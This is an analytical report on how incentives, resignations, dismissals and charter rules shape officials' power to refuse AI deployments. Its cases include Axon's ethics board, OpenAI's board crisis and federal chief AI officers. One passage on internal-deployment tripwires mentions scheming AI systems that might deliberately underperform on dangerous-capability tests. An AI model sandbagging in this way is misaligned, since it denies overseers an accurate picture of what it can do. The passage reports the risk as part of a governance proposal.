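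In practice, F is often smaller than it looks. A refusal annoys people the same week, but a failure may come to light three years later, when the officer has moved on or nobody remembers who approved the tool. An even chance of escaping blame effectively halves F, so the officer in the example refuses only if the risk of failure is above 40 per cent. An officer can reduce F further by not asking for a test, because it is hard to blame someone for a risk that nobody measured.

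An officer may also prefer a hold to a veto for personal reasons. If an outright refusal loses the officer five times as much goodwill as a short hold, the officer will impose a hold at a much lower level of risk than a veto. That can be good for everyone if the tool must pass a useful test before the hold is lifted, but it can also mean that a dangerous tool is released after only a short delay.

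### What ethics staff have told interviewers

No study seems to measure F or R for CAIOs. The nearest evidence comes from interviews with people who work on ethics or responsible AI at companies. Most of them have less rank and formal power than a CAIO, so they are probably penalized more for objecting and blamed less for approving.

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) based *Owning Ethics* on fieldwork and interviews with 17 people at well-known companies with offices in California and more than 1,000 employees. They call these people "ethics owners" because most were formally responsible for ethics across several teams. One said that tech employees "are incentivized by revenue generated; by launching things; by user engagement". When ethics owners met, they nearly always discussed how to get some measure of ethics into their companies' annual staff reviews. Metcalf and colleagues add that companies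 rarely speak of products they chose not to launch, so an employee who stops a launch can't easily cite that when applying for a promotion or another job.

Some staff were not paid for the work. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Eleven of them did their responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and many volunteers on one team had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. In several organisations, volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were being prepared for release, and the company set up a full-time team only when their results persuaded it to.

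These volunteers don't fit the model. An employee who never volunteers to check for bias is unlikely to be blamed for it, so the volunteers' F was close to zero. Their R was not, yet they raised objections anyway. People have consciences and professional pride, so an organisation that appoints a stubborn officer may get more refusals than its bonus scheme alone would produce. Relying on such people is fragile, though, as some of those Rakova and colleagues interviewed described stress from the work, and some had left their organisations by October 2020.

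*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest account of how addressing ethical concerns can hurt individual employees. It draws on 25 interviews, 21 with people involved in AI ethics and four with people who worked on machine learning more generally. Leaders set launch dates with "investor expectations" in mind, and product managers controlled the time and money that a fairness test would need. Promotions depended on the company's main metrics, so employees who paused to deal with an ethical concern put their careers at risk. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch.

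Objections were hard to make even when the company's own figures might support them. An intern called James had to show that a platform would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He didn't see anyone produce such evidence while he was there. The product team didn't have to prove that the feature was safe, so uncertainty favoured the team.

Dave, another interviewee, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the person who discovered a serious problem just before or after a launch, and he saw no protection for anyone who reported one. In the model's terms, his F and R were both high. Resigning avoided both costs, but the company lost the person most likely to notice the problem. Several interviewees thought that colleagues from marginalised backgrounds faced more of this pressure, and many mentioned Timnit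 Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

Reorganisations made matters worse. James had three bosses in three months, and ethics staff lost allies they had spent a long time winning over. Frequent reorganisations probably also lower F for whoever approves a product, since the team that approved it may no longer exist when the product fails.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined to take part because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The sample could exaggerate the problem if unhappy staff were the most willing to talk, or understate it if the most frightened stayed silent. A small minority of participants described a better system, in which a compulsory assessment sent sensitive uses to a committee for approval. Most of that minority liked it, presumably because an employee who follows a required procedure isn't personally starting a conflict.

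More recent research suggests that the work has become more professional but the rewards have not improved as much. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found greater awareness and more routine procedures, but also limited training and uneven support from employers. Of these studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so researchers know a good deal about how staff describe their incentives but very little about what happens when a company changes them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) cites several studies that warn of reviews turning into box-ticking.

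Leaders may be able to lower R without changing anyone's bonus. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, found that the odds of following each responsible AI practice were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high where leaders were committed as where the organisation offered no support. If a fifth of unsupported managers followed a practice, between about a third and a half of those with committed leaders would. Ethical principles and company policies were also linked to every practice. The study doesn't report the same consistent link for formal incentives, the fourth condition it analysed. Companies with committed leaders may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that a speech from the chief executive would have the same effect.

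### Where federal officers go next

A CAIO may also think about their next job. In October 2026, Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* examined the later careers of 27 former federal CAIOs and concluded that the post "mostly reinforces existing careers rather than redirecting them".

Travis Hoppe spent 15 years in federal science and data jobs and became the first chief AI officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in an acting capacity. He is now chief AI officer at GroundVue, which uses AI to help city and county leaders analyse public meetings, according to GovCIO's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, was listed as leader of the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers Council. In July 2026 he was about to return to Palantir, as Robles, DiMolfetta and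 Kelley (2026) reported in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*.

The Brookings finding is some evidence against the suspicion that technologists and civil servants take the post to get into the AI industry and approve tools to improve their chances. If that were common, more of the 27 should have changed careers. But an officer who came from a software company and plans to go back wouldn't be changing careers, and would still have a reason to stay on good terms with vendors. Going back isn't evidence that the next employer influenced any decision. A career civil servant has a different reason to approve a tool, because the deputy secretary who wants it may also control the officer's next promotion.

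The study tracked where the officers went next, which is weak evidence of what they gained or lost by particular decisions in office. Finding that out would require comparing the later jobs of CAIOs who refused tools with those of CAIOs who approved similar ones. Agencies almost never name the officer who refused a tool, so nobody can yet sort the 27 into those two groups.

### Shares and stock market listings

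The people who decide on model releases at AI companies may own shares as well as draw a salary. Shares partly correct the flaw in a fixed penalty, because their value rises with a successful product and falls further after a worse failure. Suppose an executive owns 1 per cent of the company in the earlier example. Launching the $3 million project adds $30,000 to the value of the executive's shares. A 5 per cent chance of $100 million in damage takes away an expected $50,000 if the company pays for all of it, so the executive refuses to launch, as the organisation should.

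That result depends on the executive keeping the shares. If the executive sells half of them after the launch but before anyone learns of the danger, the executive's expected loss falls to $25,000 and the executive prefers to launch. The result also depends on who pays for the damage. If the company pays only $40 million and the public bears the rest, the executive expects to lose $20,000 and again prefers to launch.

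Shares do the least to discourage the largest harms, because their value can't fall below zero. An executive at a company worth $100 billion loses the full value of their shares if the company has to pay for $100 billion of damage, and loses no more if the damage is $500 billion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is about harm on this scale.

A coming stock market listing can make delay more expensive, because postponing a flagship model could reduce the price investors will pay on the day. Founders and staff usually have few chances to sell their shares before the listing. They can sell more easily afterward, so it matters how long they must wait. An agreement that bars sales for two years would keep the executive exposed to most failures that appear in that time, whereas a bar of a few months might expire before the first serious complaint. Investors also exert pressure before any listing.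 Metcalf and colleagues heard that investors, who often make up most of a company's board, can undermine people who want to put ethics first.

A listed company must tell investors about its risks. Metcalf and colleagues cite a filing in which Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned that ethical problems with AI products could hurt its revenue. A reviewer can quote such a warning to a chief executive, but a company can also repeat it every year without changing anything.

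Some companies try to keep shareholders' interests from influencing safety decisions. OpenAI does this with its rule for directors, and Anthropic does it with its trust. Neither arrangement covers the staff who test a model or recommend its release, so an assessor should ask what shares those people hold and when they can sell them.

### When refusing pays

Companies can also lose a great deal by approving the wrong project, through lawsuits, lost customers or months of bad publicity. One interviewee told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money". Another said that senior executives and directors pay attention partly because they are liable in some countries. In the example, the company has a financial reason to refuse the project if it expects to bear more than $60 million of the $100 million harm, since 5 per cent of $60 million is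 $3 million, the project's value.

Several people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues said leaders saw reputational risk as the biggest incentive for responsible AI. Some staff used this concern by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a product. The interviewees in Ali and colleagues' study agreed that regulation would make leaders take ethics more seriously, especially if it carried fines. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) found that well-established governance in public bodies generally existed only where the law required it.

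Fear of bad publicity works best against harms that make a good news story. A chatbot that flirts with children will reach the newspapers, but a scoring tool that makes people with irregular earnings wait longer for rent may never, because each family sees only its own delay. Most of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues heard about acted on such problems only under outside pressure, often after catastrophic media coverage. By then the company is dealing with a failure that a refusal could have prevented.

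The person who decides also has to share the company's interest. If a project could lose the company $100 million but refusing it would lose the CAIO half a year's pay, the CAIO will approve it unless the directors change how a refusal affects that pay. The directors have good reason to do so if they expect to be sued. A public agency's leaders have less reason, because the families can't get their housing assistance elsewhere and can't sue under M-25-21.

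## What resignations, dismissals and disbanded boards show

A chief AI officer (CAIO) or board member who loses an argument about a launch can keep arguing or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book mainly about customers who stop buying from a declining firm and members who quit a declining organisation. Customers who leave hurt a firm by reducing its sales. A reviewer's resignation doesn't directly reduce sales, and the organisation saves a salary until it finds a successor. The resignation therefore hurts the organisation only if others, such as customers, employees, investors or Congress, notice and care.

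Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would have complained the loudest. A threat to leave can strengthen an argument, but it loses that effect once someone carries it out.

### What a departure can prove

A public resignation is good evidence that somebody disagreed strongly enough to leave, but resignations are a poor guide to how often reviewers lose, because reviewers who win usually stay and say nothing in public.

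Suppose a review board at one company wins 90 of 100 disputes, and half of its ten defeats lead to a public resignation. A second company's board wins only ten of 100, but its members need their jobs, so only one defeat in 18 leads to a resignation. Each company has five resignations, so someone who judged the boards by that count would rate them as equally weak.

A better test is what happened to the deployment afterwards. Of the best-known cases, only Axon's had a visible effect on a product.

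| Case | What happened | Effect on a deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Google's outside council, 2019 | One member resigned, employees petitioned against another, and Google closed the council | None known |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board, 2022 | Nine of 12 members resigned | Axon paused its plan for a Taser drone, but was promoting the idea again seven months later |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | The board removed the chief executive, who returned five days later | None known |
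| OpenAI's safety staff, 2024 | Several senior people resigned | None known |
| OpenAI's safety researchers, 2026 | OpenAI dismissed three of them | None known |
| Federal CAIOs, 2025 and 2026 | At least ten left or changed jobs | None known |

### Axon's Taser drone

Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras. Its AI Ethics Board, a group of outside academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers, could only advise the company, but for several years Axon often listened. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the board influenced Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. Axon also rejected some of the board's advice.

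The company then asked the board about Project ION, a Taser mounted on a drone or robot for use when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. After more than a year of work, the board voted 8–4 in May 2022 against even a narrow pilot. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the meeting, told The Record in *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school* that every member understood the case for the weapon. The majority didn't trust the country's 18,000 police agencies to use it well.

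Because Axon could go ahead anyway, the board also worked out conditions. As the Policing Project later summarised them, a drone should never fire on its own, officers should have to try to calm the situation first, and a police agency should need legislators' permission before using the weapon.

On 2 June, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced a much larger plan, under which Axon would develop Taser drones to be stationed in schools and other public places, together with surveillance cameras. The board had never considered this use. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman said he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, a step the board's operating principles required.

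Nine of the 12 members of Axon's ethics board announced their resignation on 6 June. Axon said the same day that it was pausing its Taser drone project, and MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that the pause followed the resignations.

A mass resignation does not prove that a board was powerless. Axon's board had no veto, and both its vote and Friedman's plea had failed. But Smith paused the plan on the day the members announced their exit, four days after he had presented it, so the resignations may have caused the pause.

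People also protested on social media, and the digital rights group EFF (2022) thanked them along with the board members who resigned. Smith attributed the pause to the discussion that followed his announcement. Nobody can now separate the effects of these pressures, though the resignations probably added to the publicity.

The nine who left also disagreed about the drone. One of them, the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the pilot programme. Her resignation made it harder for Axon to dismiss the walkout as bitterness among the drone's opponents after a vote.

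The pause also came before Axon had much to lose, as did the refusals at Google and IBM. In a statement quoted by Police Magazine, Smith called the school drone "an idea, not a product" and said the delivery date he had mentioned only expressed what might be possible. Axon had no finished weapon to withdraw and no customers to refund.

Axon was again promoting the idea of a Taser drone about seven months later, in January 2023, and planned to discuss drones in schools at its Las Vegas conference. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. A spokesman told The Markup that September that Axon was still exploring a Taser drone but had none for sale.

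The business description in Axon's *Form 10-K* for 2025 includes Sky-Hero's indoor drones but no drone armed with a Taser, so Axon apparently still wasn't selling one more than three and a half years after the pause. Smith had originally spoken of delivery in a few years, though, so development might have taken that long even without the resignations.

The law may be a bigger obstacle. According to the Office of Senator Jim Justice, a bill in Congress would set up a federal pilot programme for police drones carrying non-lethal weapons "such as a taser", and make it easier for SWAT teams to get permission to fly them. Norton's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which gives Axon's head-office address, lists an earlier version of the bill among its subjects for late 2025. In November 2026 Axon also agreed a $1.2 billion deal to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United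 States and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*). The deal gives Axon a much larger drone business than it had when the board resigned, though it doesn't mean that Axon will arm the drones.

The board's exit also left Axon with a weaker reviewer. In September 2022 the company introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by an Axon executive vice president, to advise on "a limited number of products per year". A year later The Markup found no public reports from the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports had disappeared. Axon's *The big picture* (2026) describes the council as giving the company's directors "insight" and helping with product reviews, but doesn't mention any power to refuse a product.

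The old board had more success persuading Axon on facial recognition. Its advice led the company to decide in 2019 to keep the technology off body cameras, and Axon did so for about six years while continuing laboratory research. In December 2025 the company began a limited trial with police in Edmonton, Canada. Smith (2025) justified the trial in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* by pointing to better accuracy and clearer rules for oversight.

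Friedman told AP he was concerned about the lack of public debate, testing and expert vetting. As chair, he might have delayed or narrowed the trial, but now he could only object in the press. The former members had also lost what their resignation statement had called an "unparalleled" early view of what Axon was considering building. A reviewer who is considering resigning has to weigh the current dispute against later ones they would have no part in.

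### Google's outside council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members included a philosopher, a drone entrepreneur, a former diplomat and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would meet four times that year, starting in April, to consider difficult questions such as facial recognition.

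Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned on 30 March. Two days later, Google employees circulated a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the Heritage Foundation's president, from the council because of her comments on transgender people and immigration. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* reported that thousands of employees supported the petition, while BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reported hundreds. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

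The case provides almost no evidence about whether such a council can stop a product, though it is often cited as a failure of AI oversight. The dispute was about who should sit on the council, which had little or no time to advise. Google did not delay any known deployment because of the council's creation or closure.

The episode is better evidence of what employees could do. The year before, they had forced Google to retreat from a military cloud-computing contract, and they then helped to end a council that senior management had chosen. Google needed its engineers, so their objections could harm the company, whereas losing eight outside advisers who were to meet four times a year caused it only some embarrassment.

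Google continued to review its AI after the council closed. Its internal committee refused the credit-scoring project a year and a half later, in October 2020, so the closure did not mean that Google would no longer turn anything down.

### OpenAI's board against its chief executive

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Removing the chief executive is the strongest power a board has over management, and OpenAI's directors could do it without anyone's consent. Altman returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

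Most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The threat worked against the directors because everyone could see that a company that sells AI models is worth very little without the people who build them. Although the directors had the formal authority to choose the chief executive, the employees had more real authority over whether the choice would stand.

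Testimony given in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that distrust of Altman led to his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors, spoke of "a pattern of behavior" and "no one single cause", Newsday reported. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, accused Altman of telling different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). No director has described the removal as an attempt to stop a model release, so the episode doesn't show whether the board could have stopped one.

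Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal" in testimony reported by Quartz (2026). He said the board had offered little justification beyond the claim that he hadn't been forthcoming enough with it. If he is right, the board weakened its own position, because employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a complaint nobody had explained. Stopping a single release might be easier than removing a chief executive. If a board delays a model for six weeks and publishes the test result that worried it, employees don't have to give up their leader. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has the power to delay releases, but the events of 2023 are a reason to ask whether employees would support it.

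Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, left the board when he returned. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley resigned, while Newsday reported that she and Toner were "ousted". Both descriptions can be accurate, because people who have lost a fight for control often resign as part of the settlement. Anyone sorting departures into resignations and dismissals should therefore find out what would have happened if the person had refused to leave.

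### The people who left OpenAI in 2024

Sutskever and Jan Leike announced in May 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but Leike wrote on X that the team had struggled to get enough and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

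Leike's complaint is more useful to an assessor than a general statement of concern because the assessor could check it against OpenAI's records of how much computing power the team asked for and how much it got. The purpose of OpenAI's computing power came up again at the 2026 trial, where Rosie Campbell, a former employee, agreed that the company needed a great deal of it for commercial products but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

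Other departures had more mixed causes. Sutskever had helped remove Altman six months earlier, so he might have left even if the safety team had received everything it wanted. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very advanced AI, left in October 2024. He had been one of the nine who resigned from Axon's board in protest, but he left OpenAI mainly to do independent research and publish more freely, although he warned that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready.

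None of these people is known to have stopped or delayed a model by leaving. OpenAI had released GPT-4o the day before Sutskever announced his departure, and kept it on the market. About two weeks later, the board set up the Safety and Security Committee. The departures may have encouraged the board to act, but they achieved little because the committee was at first only advisory.

Resignations at OpenAI led to better exit terms for people who left later. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later spoke about the GPT-4 test in India, had declined to sign when he left that spring. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

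Non-disparagement agreements distort the evidence from departures. If ten people leave a safety team and only one criticises the company, the other nine may have had no complaint, or they may have kept quiet to avoid losing shares. Before interpreting their silence, an assessor should ask whether they signed such an agreement, whether it has expired and what they would lose by breaking it.

People who stay can also achieve things that outsiders never see. Some who still worked at OpenAI may have argued in private for the September 2024 change that made the committee independent of management, and they would have had good reason not to take credit for it. It would be unfair to assume that those who stayed cared less about safety than those who left.

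### Three dismissals and two accounts

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2 October 2026) includes reports that some of the information they allegedly shared might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The fullest public account of the dispute is *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, Associated Press, 9 October 2026).

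OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It didn't describe the information or say what each of them had done with it.

Korbak said the reason given to him was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni worked on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

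OpenAI's claim that the researcher broke a rule and his claim that he was doing safety work could both be true. Someone whose job is to brief an outside evaluator can still send the evaluator a document that company policy forbids him to share. It is harder to tell why the company chose to dismiss him. An outsider would need to see the policy, the material and how the company treated other employees who had broken the same policy for commercial reasons. None of this is public.

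Neither account describes an attempt to stop a release, and no known deployment changed because of the dismissals. OpenAI's management cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September over poor alignment results, at about the time the company dismissed people who worked on safety. The dismissals alone therefore can't show that it had stopped caring about safety.

They are stronger evidence about what people risk by passing on bad news. Suppose a colleague now thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will lose her job if she talks frankly to an evaluator, and that losing it would cost her two years' pay. The expected cost of the conversation is a fifth of a year's pay, twice what refusing cost the officer in the earlier example. That officer would have lost half a year's pay if a project they had approved did harm. At the higher cost, the officer would act only if the risk of harm were above 40 per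 cent, instead of 20.

The three researchers wrote that they feared the messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. This effect doesn't depend on whose account of the dismissal is right. If OpenAI really was enforcing an ordinary rule about documents, it could limit the damage by telling staff exactly what they may share with METR. If it speaks only vaguely about trust, employees have to guess, and cautious ones will assume that silence is safest. Whistleblower law may protect some disclosures, but few people want to risk their jobs to find out whether it covers theirs.

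### Turnover among federal officers

Many federal CAIOs have left since the start of 2025. GovCIO Media's roster of 19 October 2026, which covers 25 departments and agencies, lists the officer as "unknown" at six: Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Justice, the Social Security Administration and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Another seven, including State, Veterans Affairs and NASA, have only an acting officer. This means 13 of the 25 have no publicly identifiable permanent CAIO.

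An agency whose CAIO is "unknown" may still have one. It may have appointed someone without updating its website, and the reporters relied partly on LinkedIn profiles. But M-25-21 gives the CAIO decisions that nobody else can make, and the public can't hold anyone responsible for those decisions without knowing who has the job.

The dates and new jobs suggest ordinary reasons for many of the exits:

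- **Change of administration.** The officers at State, Justice and CISA left between January and early 2025, as President Trump returned to office.
- **Another job.** Eric Sidle moved from Housing and Urban Development to become chief information officer at the Interior Department, and Brian Peltier left Social Security for another agency after 22 years. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, went back to Palantir.
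- **No reason given.** The officers at the National Science Foundation, the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission and Homeland Security left between January and August 2026.

The first group could include people who objected to the new administration's approach to AI, since a resignation in protest in January 2025 would look the same as a routine handover. Barbaccia's exit looks less like a protest. An OMB spokesperson praised his "excellent job" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*), although officials usually praise departing colleagues.

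GovCIO Media doesn't link any of these exits to a dispute over a particular deployment. That is weak evidence that there was none, because a roster mostly lists who holds a post and rarely includes why the last person left. A CAIO who resigned over a tool might also keep quiet to be able to work for the government again. Brookings found that most former officers continued their existing careers, which is consistent with ordinary job moves but doesn't rule out a private disagreement.

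Antoine McCord became CAIO at Homeland Security in March 2025, while also serving as its chief information officer, and left in August 2026. During those 17 months, immigration agents began using the Mobile Fortify app before its safeguards were finished. The app was still in use in June 2026, two months before he left. His departure doesn't show whether he objected to the app, supported it or had little to do with it.

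A vacancy can matter more than the reason for it. If an agency has no CAIO, nobody can grant a waiver from the minimum practices or certify a pilot, which formally makes the rules stricter. But a programme office can still decide that its tool isn't high-impact, and nobody can reverse that decision. An office that wants to avoid the minimum practices will find this easier than asking for a waiver. An acting CAIO can reverse the decision, but may hesitate if the programme office's allies will help choose the permanent one.

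The gap at Homeland Security came at a particularly bad time because the directive that lets its CAIO lift the department's ban on improper large-scale surveillance took effect in September 2026. Kyle Schutt had replaced McCord as acting chief information officer by October, but GovCIO Media couldn't establish whether he was also the CAIO. So the public didn't know who could lift the ban, or who would have to refuse if an immigration agency asked for it to be lifted.

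## How to set up and test a power to refuse

A charter that lets a chief AI officer (CAIO) or review board stop a deployment has to settle what teams must submit, what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer, who may refuse, who may overrule a refusal, who appoints and removes the reviewer, and who outside the organisation hears about a dispute. A stronger rule on any of these usually slows decisions, makes people less candid or stops some good projects. Schuett and colleagues think that no single design suits every company. They also warn that apparent formalities, such as how many members must be present for a vote, can greatly affect how well a board works.

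### What teams must submit

A team can avoid a review by the way it describes its project, so the duty to submit should be triggered by something the project needs, such as money or access to data. At the housing agency, the finance office could refuse to pay for any software without a review number, and the IT office could refuse to connect that software to case files. A tool that the programme office calls "workflow software" would then need a number too.

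The drawback of a broad duty to register is the number of projects it covers. If the agency buys or updates 1,000 pieces of software a year and someone spends ten minutes on each, sorting them takes about 170 hours, or a month of one person's work. Reviewing each one for two days would take 2,000 working days, or about nine full-time staff for a year. A broad duty to register is therefore practical only if most registered projects need no further review.

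A rule that covers only releases misses the models that an AI company uses internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) propose that companies test their most advanced systems before their own staff use them. Certain test results, called tripwires, would oblige the company to add safeguards or even keep the system out of use. Systems that don't reach a tripwire would face no extra restrictions, which keeps the burden low but makes the safeguards depend heavily on the tests. The proposal is partly about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Such a system might avoid a tripwire by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

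Teams also need to resubmit tools that change. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a review of 274 academic and industry sources, found that ethical risk assessment is often a one-off exercise based on subjective judgement. A charter can list the changes that send an approved tool back to the reviewer, such as a new group of users, a new source of data or permission to act without a person's approval. If the charter sent back every vendor update, the reviewer would have little time for anything else.

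### What silence means

The rules can let a project launch if the reviewer misses the deadline, or make it wait. US chemicals law has used both approaches. Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took no action within a 90-day review period. Congress then required the EPA to decide on each new chemical before production begins, and the agency has often missed the 90-day deadline since. The newer rule keeps unreviewed chemicals off the market, but manufacturers have to wait when the agency is short of staff.

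An AI review board faces the same choice. Suppose it receives 200 projects a year and has time to review 50. If projects can launch unless the board objects, 150 launch without review. If they need the board's approval, 150 wait, and the chief executive will probably abolish the board before long.

The charter can avoid both results by treating high-impact projects differently. If 30 of the 200 are high-impact, those 30 wait until the board approves them, and the other 170 may launch after ten working days. The board can then study all 30 and a random 20 of the rest. This works only if someone other than the sponsor can decide which projects are high-impact, as federal CAIOs can.

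Even for high-impact projects, a reviewer shouldn't be able to block a tool indefinitely by not answering. If the reviewer misses a deadline, the file could go to a named superior, who must either make the decision or find the reviewer more staff.

Voting rules can have the same effect as a rule about silence. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board may be unable to adopt some decisions if it needs too large a majority or too many members present. Suppose seven members of a ten-member board attend, and four of them oppose a tool. The tool launches if a refusal needs six votes, but stays off if an approval needs six. The board should also be able to call its own meetings, since it can't respond to an emergency if it meets only when the company asks.

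### Who may refuse

The charter needs a sentence that names the person or body who can refuse and covers systems already in use as well as new ones. For example, it could say, "Nobody may put a high-impact AI system into use, or keep it in use, without the CAIO's written approval." Without the words "or keep it in use", the CAIO would lose the power to refuse a system once it launched.

One officer can decide faster than a committee and is easier to hold responsible. A committee can cover more subjects, though Lu and colleagues warn that it may still lack the expertise for a particular case. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could invite outside experts for such a case and even give them a vote on it. For example, a board of lawyers and engineers might give a radiologist a vote on a tool that reads X-rays.

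Stix and colleagues would divide the work between two groups. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test a new system and write a report. An independent Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then decide whether the company could use the system, who could use it and for what. The board could ask for more tests or an outside assessment, audit who had access, and see records of how staff used the system.

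Separating the testers from the people who decide makes it harder for a team to approve its own work, but the board may then know only what the testers tell it. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can withhold information, delay it or hide it in long documents. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that a subordinate who expects a refusal will do this. The board should therefore be able to see the original test data and talk to staff without their managers present. Schuett and colleagues expect internal auditors and outside assurance firms to be the most objective sources.

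A reviewer with a veto may also refuse too much, particularly if people remember only the approvals that went wrong. The charter can require the reviewer to state, with every refusal, what evidence would change their mind. A year later, someone can check whether other organisations used the refused tools safely. If most did, the reviewer's standard is probably too strict.

### The authority of bank validators

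Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. Separate staff, called validators, check the models that their colleagues build or buy. In 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on how banks should manage the risk of a faulty model.

OCC (2011) advised that staff who control model risk "should have the authority to restrict the use of models". If validation revealed serious deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them. If it couldn't fix them, it should reject the model. Control staff could make temporary exceptions, subject to other checks such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on the model's use.

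To give validators a reason to use this authority, the guidance also recommended tying their pay and performance reviews to the quality of their validation work and how critical and unbiased it was. A validator who found a serious fault would then gain from reporting it. The regulators also warned that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them, so a satisfied programme office is weak evidence that its tool works.

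The OCC suggested judging validators' influence by looking for cases in which their work had led a bank to change a model or its use. An assessor can ask a CAIO for the same kind of evidence. Three dated examples of tools that changed because of the CAIO's work are better evidence of influence than an organisation chart that shows the CAIO near the top.

Validators lost much of this support in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 2011 guidance and said supervisors would not criticize banks merely for failing to follow its replacement. That replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), still calls for critical review by experts with enough standing to bring about changes, but it drops the sentence about authority to restrict a model. It also allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validating it,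 with suitable controls. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents.

Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank can also keep validators' power to block models in its own policy, and has a financial reason to, because it loses money when its credit models fail. However, a validator who wants to block a model can no longer tell the head of lending that regulators expect validators to have that power.

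According to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026), the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told examiners in August to focus on material financial risks. A validator who objects that a model treats some customers badly may therefore get less help from examiners than one who expects large losses.

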